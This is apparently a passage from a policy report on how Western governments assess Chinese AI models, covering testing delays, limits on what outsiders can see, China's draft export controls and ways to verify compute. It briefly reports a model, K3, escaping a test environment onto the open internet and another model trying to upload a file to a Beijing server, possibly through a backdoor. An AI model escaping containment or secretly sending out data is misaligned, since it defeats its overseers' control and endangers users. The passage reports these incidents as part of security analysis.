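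Remler also proposes that the State Department meet monthly with nine partners, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan but not France, to agree on a common way of testing Chinese models and on when to release the results. Remler would dissolve the group if it achieved nothing measurable in its first year.

The argument for speed is that companies start using a new model within days. Remler thinks even a preliminary warning is better than letting American firms adopt a Chinese model with no independent assessment. In August, Remler cited the K3 test as proof that the government could publish in days.

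But the K3 assessment took more than twice as long as the proposed limit and still included none of the three tests on Remler's minimum list. The testers noted that K3's safeguards hadn't stopped it from hacking, but published no results on hijacking, jailbreaks or censorship. CAISI had GLM-5.2's weights and 22 days to assess it, and tested mathematics, science, software, hacking, hijacking and safeguards. It also checked its set-up by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores, while the institutes reported no such check for K3.

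A short test can also miss behaviour that appears only with longer use. In August, K3 got out of a test environment and onto the open internet while outside researchers were measuring its performance, according to Khanna. One researcher said it was "very good at following a goal by any means necessary". A customer deciding whether to let K3 work unsupervised would probably have cared more about this than about its ExploitBench score.

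More time doesn't guarantee a broader assessment, though. CAISI published no censorship results for GLM-5.2 either, even though it had three weeks and instructions to study censorship. Khanna suspects a change of policy.

Another problem with the 72-hour limit is that developers now often announce a model before they publish its weights. If the 72 hours start at the announcement, testers have to use a version that somebody else may control. If they start when the weights come out, attackers can download the model up to three days before the government publishes anything. Attackers didn't get this head start with K3, but the testers had to use a version that somebody else may have controlled.

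Governments could compromise by publishing a narrow result quickly and a full one a few weeks later. UK AISI and CAISI called their K3 assessment preliminary, which implied that more would follow. They updated the page on August 12, but it still covered only the same two hacking tests, and NIST had listed no fuller assessment of K3 by early December.

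## What can governments not see, and what if Chinese developers stop publishing?

British and American testers could examine Kimi K3 within a week because Moonshot had made it available, but they had no way to examine whatever Moonshot was training next. Many Chinese models are free to download, but there is still a lot that foreign governments can't test, and there would be much more if the developers stopped publishing weights.

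### What outsiders can't test now

Chinese developers probably don't keep finished models secret for long, because they compete fiercely and an unreleased model loses its value within months. Alibaba opened a limited preview of its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, only five days before launch (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). But a developer could keep its best model in-house to speed up its own research, and outsiders might notice only that its later releases improved faster than expected. An intelligence agency might learn more, but its information would soon be out of date.

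Military and security-service systems are even harder to observe. China's armed forces can download the same models as anyone else, train them further on secret data and use them on closed networks. This takes little hardware. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that a developer may need 10,000 or even 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but only a few to run it. Kimi K3 is unusually large and would need about 32 H200s. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts each, they would draw:

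32 × 1.4 kW ≈ 45 kW

Many fast car chargers draw more than that, so a satellite would not help. Tenders and papers by military researchers show what the military wants or has tried, but not what it uses. It is safest to assume that the armed forces have at least the best model the public can download.

A secret military model far ahead of the companies' models is less likely. Training it would take a large cluster and some of China's best researchers, and Barnett thinks a government might struggle to recruit those researchers unnoticed because there are so few of them. But Beijing could avoid that problem by asking a company to train the model, since the researchers wouldn't have to change jobs.

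Estimates of China's total computing power often start from spending. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for the commission that advises Congress on China, cites an estimate that the main Chinese cloud companies invested less than $40 billion in 2025. Bank of America's figure for China was $98 billion. The two probably count different things, but an official who needs a total has to choose between them. Counting buildings can overstate the computing power in use. Data centres in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were only 20 to 30 percent in use, even though the three offered to cut cloud providers' power bills by up to half. Smuggled chips lead to underestimates because they often leave no records.

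Testers can also miss things in a model they have downloaded. Stan reports that in October the Canadian developer Cohere said an open Alibaba model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test in an isolated environment. This could have been a deliberate backdoor, or the model could simply have learned the behavior from training examples that used Chinese servers.

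Rare behaviour is easy to miss. Suppose a model does something like this once in 100,000 tasks. A tester who ran 1,000 tasks would see it with a probability of only:

1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1 percent

Companies that gave the model a million tasks a day would see the behaviour about ten times a day if they checked for it. Businesses that log their AI agents' actions are therefore a useful source, provided they report what they find. Government testers can then try to reproduce the behaviour if they have the model's weights. If the behaviour depended on a secret phrase, however, even a million ordinary tasks would probably not reveal it.

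### Why Chinese companies publish

Publishing weights helps a little-known company find users. Luong describes how newer developers such as Moonshot and MiniMax used popular open models to attract talent, investors and customers. Publishing weights also saves scarce chips, since customers can run the models on their own machines instead of the developer's. And it lets Chinese companies build on one another's work without paying for pre-training. By the end of 2025, developers had made more than 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models.

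The Chinese government has encouraged open-source AI for years. Its 2017 national AI plan promoted open-source platforms, later plans repeated the aim, and several local governments have put millions into open-source AI. Open models also reduce China's dependence on foreign software. Luong does not settle whether China prefers openness or adopted it because American export controls left it short of chips. The answer matters for forecasting because, if the shortage prompted the policy, China could abandon it once the shortage ends.

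Officials are also proud of the results. In September an assistant commerce minister said people around the world had downloaded Chinese models more than 10 billion times, according to 羊城派's *商务部：中国的人工智能大模型全球累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026).

The commercial reasons for publishing may weaken as the companies grow. Once customers know the Kimi or Qwen name, the developer would rather sell them a service than let other hosts sell its model for less. Z.ai and MiniMax now also have shareholders to satisfy. American restrictions could discourage publishing too. If Western companies couldn't use Chinese models, the developers would gain less by publishing them, and Western governments would lose information as a side effect of their own policy.

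### Signs of a retreat

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on November 16, 2026 without publishing its weights, though it still plans to publish the smaller Qwen4 models. Stan contrasts this with earlier Qwen flagships, but PyTorchKR's *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026) reports that Qwen3.8-Max, from August, was the first Max model with public weights. After that one exception, Alibaba has returned to withholding the weights of its Max models.

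Foreign testers didn't lose much in November, either. In Alibaba's published results, Qwen4-Max came first on only four of 16 benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of computer tasks, it scored 48.5, while Kimi K3.1 scored 67.2. Moonshot had published K3.1 Pro's weights less than two weeks earlier.

Some companies have tightened their licences. Moonshot released K3 under a custom licence, while DeepSeek used the permissive MIT licence for V4 Pro. A stricter licence mostly affects companies that want to sell products based on the model. Government testers can still download the weights, and criminals will ignore the licence.

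The reports about Beijing are more worrying for foreign governments. In July, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) carried a Reuters account of meetings between officials and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The commerce ministry led the talks, which covered limits on open and closed models and, according to Reuters' sources, on unreleased ones. The sources didn't know whether or when any limits would take effect. At a roundtable in May, Chinese legal experts had proposed barring the most sensitive frontier models from public release or restricting them to domestic use.

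Kendra Schaefer, head of technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium, discussed the July talks on the Trivium China Podcast. According to Trivium, Beijing was trying to balance the competitiveness of Chinese models against the security risks.

### The October draft

On October 16, the commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), and the science ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports. 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, explains that the draft would restrict the core technology of a large model that meets any one of these conditions:

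- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the ten most capable in the world.

Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed the parameter limit. DeepSeek V4 Pro falls below it, with 1.6 trillion parameters, but Rong counts it among the top ten. The draft exempts technology that is already public, which covers the other three models, which have open weights, but not ERNIE 5.0, whose weights Baidu has kept private.

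The exemption doesn't clearly protect future releases. The commerce ministry's spokesperson told reporters that companies publishing AI technology as open source would get automatic licences and could publish almost as soon as they reported their plans. If so, Beijing would know about a major release before it happened. Officials could presumably also stop one by withdrawing the automatic licence, which would be much easier than writing a new law.

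The draft would not restrict access through apps, websites and programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). But the ministry said that installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export, and that terms would be easier for lower-risk cases such as a Chinese company's own overseas cloud. Under the draft, Alibaba could sell the British government online access to Qwen4-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, but would apparently need a licence to install it on British servers, where UK AISI would want to test it.

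The ministries would ban exports of some of the technologies entirely. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) mentions AI agents that serve national defence and models trained on key sensitive data. The ministries would also ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI and restrict AI tools that help find software flaws. If officials interpret these categories broadly, they could delay a general-purpose model that is very good at hacking, such as GLM-5.3.

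Public comments closed on November 15. Until the ministries adopt a final list, companies must register certain transfers of the listed technologies and state the recipient, the country and the intended use. So far the draft mainly gives Beijing the means to restrict releases later.

### What would be lost?

The table compares today's situation with two possible ones. In the middle column, developers keep their weights private but let foreigners use the models online. In the last column, they keep the weights private and give foreigners no online access.

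| What a government wants to know | Public weights | Online access only | No foreign access |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | Its own tests, in secret | Tests that the developer can watch | Papers, leaks and intelligence |
| Hacking ability without safeguards | Its own tests | A floor only | Intelligence, if any |
| Rare or hidden behaviour | Repeatable tests | Tests of a model that may change | Almost nothing |
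| Size and design | In the files | Company claims, price and speed | Company claims, if any |
| What attackers can download | The model itself | Older models | Older models |

Testers with only online access could still estimate how far China lags, because benchmarks can be run through a programming interface. But the developer would see the testers' secret questions, so the testers would need new ones for each model, which would be expensive and make scores harder to compare over time. The developer could also recognise a tester's account and secretly supply a better-behaved version of the model.

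On the other hand, closed weights would make the models less dangerous, because attackers couldn't strip out the safeguards or work unobserved, and a developer could close their accounts. An official who worries mainly about cybercrime might reasonably welcome the change, even though colleagues who track Chinese progress would know less.

A ban on foreign access would be hard to enforce for any model that millions of Chinese people used. Diplomats and businesspeople in Beijing could try the model, and Chinese users would post their results. The US government ran into a similar problem in June, when it barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

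If a company used a model only in-house and published nothing about it, the silence might still be a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. An analyst could similarly watch for researchers named on DeepSeek's papers who stop publishing. Flyorov could infer that a project existed but not how far it had got, and an analyst today would have the same problem.

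### Substitutes for published weights

Researchers have proposed several other ways to follow a rival's progress, mostly while studying how to verify an international agreement. Scher, Thiergart and Barnett are linked to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to be able to halt AI development. Their studies therefore deal mainly with how to tell whether a country is breaking a limit on training, which is easier than telling how good its best model is.

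Analysts can estimate how large a model a developer could train by counting its chips. Take the data centre with a 100-megawatt supply, which has room for about 71,000 H100s. If they ran for 90 days at 35 percent of their top speed, as DeepSeek's chips did for V3, they would perform:

71,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.35 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations

That is almost 13 times the 1.5 × 10²⁵ that Luong gives for Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's flagship in 2025. But if only a quarter of the site were in use, the figure would fall to about 5 × 10²⁵. It is even harder to estimate a model's ability from the number of operations used to train it. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of anywhere from three to 60 each year, so analysts who agreed about the chips could still disagree widely about what the model can do.

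Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would rather track chips than search for secret data centres. Only a few factories make advanced chips, hidden sites may be hard to find, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run across many sites. They also think it would be difficult to tell from power use what a rival's chips were doing if the rival was trying to hide it. The main objection to tracking chips is that China increasingly makes its own, and foreign governments can't ask Huawei for its sales records as they can Nvidia.

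The prices of a public AI service give outsiders hints at best about the size of its model, because companies set prices to win customers. Qwen4-Max uses 71 billion parameters for each token, a quarter fewer than the 95 billion Qwen3.8-Max uses, and Alibaba also cut its price for input by a quarter. An outsider could have guessed the change in size almost exactly from that price cut. But Alibaba also cut the price of stored input by 70 percent, and anyone who relied on that figure would have greatly overestimated the reduction in size.

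People who work on a model know far more about it than outsiders can infer from its prices. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well, and note that they have strong precedents. But interviews need the consent of the country concerned, and a Chinese engineer who talked without it would take a huge risk. At the meetings Reuters described, officials discussed treating any leak of proprietary AI technology as an offence under the national security law. Human sources would become more valuable, and probably scarcer, if Chinese developers stopped publishing weights.

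Mutual verification could produce the most reliable information. Scher and Thiergart said inspectors could start counting chips in declared data centres immediately if governments let them in. Secure hardware might also allow one country to test another's unreleased model without seeing its weights. They expected basic versions of this soon, but doubted that existing chips could resist attack by a well-resourced state. Most of the other methods they described needed years of research.

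These methods require political will that neither Washington nor Beijing has shown, and a government that had just closed its models to protect its secrets would be unlikely to admit inspectors. Barnett notes that states may also refuse to include military sites in inspections, and without access to those sites an inspector can't rule out a secret programme.

The substitutes would work better together than separately. If chip counts, prices and an informant all suggested a big new model, an agency could be fairly confident that one was coming. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think governments can probably see a good deal of one another's AI projects as long as frontier training needs many thousands of chips, but warn that this could change. They list how to measure America's lead as a question that still needs research. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety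 Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests that a government-run American project should have a division to track rivals and plan what to do if one built artificial general intelligence. This is a sensible precaution because warning may come late or not at all.

### Mistakes in both directions

A government that can't see a rival's work may overestimate it. During the Second World War, scientists in Britain and America feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first, and their fear helped to start the Manhattan Project. The fear was reasonable, because German chemists had discovered fission and Germany still had excellent physicists. But in 1942 the German authorities decided against a full-scale effort to build a bomb. In November 1944, an American mission called Alsos found papers in Strasbourg showing how far behind the Germans were. The Manhattan Project continued, although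 one of its physicists, Joseph Rotblat, left.

American intelligence then made the opposite mistake about the Soviet Union. In 1949 its analysts thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb, but the Soviets tested one in August 1949.

Western observers have sometimes overrated Chinese AI in much the same way. In June 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. Some commentators took this as a sign that China had pulled ahead. That October Nicolas Chaillan, who had just resigned as the US Air Force's chief software officer, told the *Financial Times* that China's victory in AI was "already a done deal". When ChatGPT came out 13 months later, no Chinese company had a chatbot as good.

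But the West does not habitually overrate China. In 2023 Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding argued in *Foreign Affairs*, with good evidence at the time, that China's AI prowess was largely an illusion and that its language models were well behind. Officials who still believed this in January 2025 were unprepared for R1. American officials also seem to have underestimated Kimi K3 before its release, though some commentators made exaggerated claims about it afterward.

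Many of the overestimates came from counting inputs, such as parameters, papers and government plans. Official totals can lead to the same error. China's State Council Information Office claimed 1,509 open models in July 2025, while Epoch AI counted 337 by the end of that year. Luong explains that some counts include every modified copy as a new model. Mistakes about published models can also overstate America's contribution. A table in Luong's paper lists Qwen and Meta's Llama as the basis of R1, but DeepSeek built R1 on its own V3 and used Qwen and Llama only for smaller versions.

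A government that wrongly believes China is only weeks behind may decide it has no time for safety tests, as some American politicians already argue, and its fear may push Beijing to hurry too. Underestimating China's progress leaves banks and hospitals unprepared for attacks that a Chinese model has made easier. Downloadable models help testers limit both mistakes. If testers lost access to the weights, and later to the online services, estimates of China's lag would probably differ even more than they do now, and people on every side would find it easier to believe the estimate that suited them.
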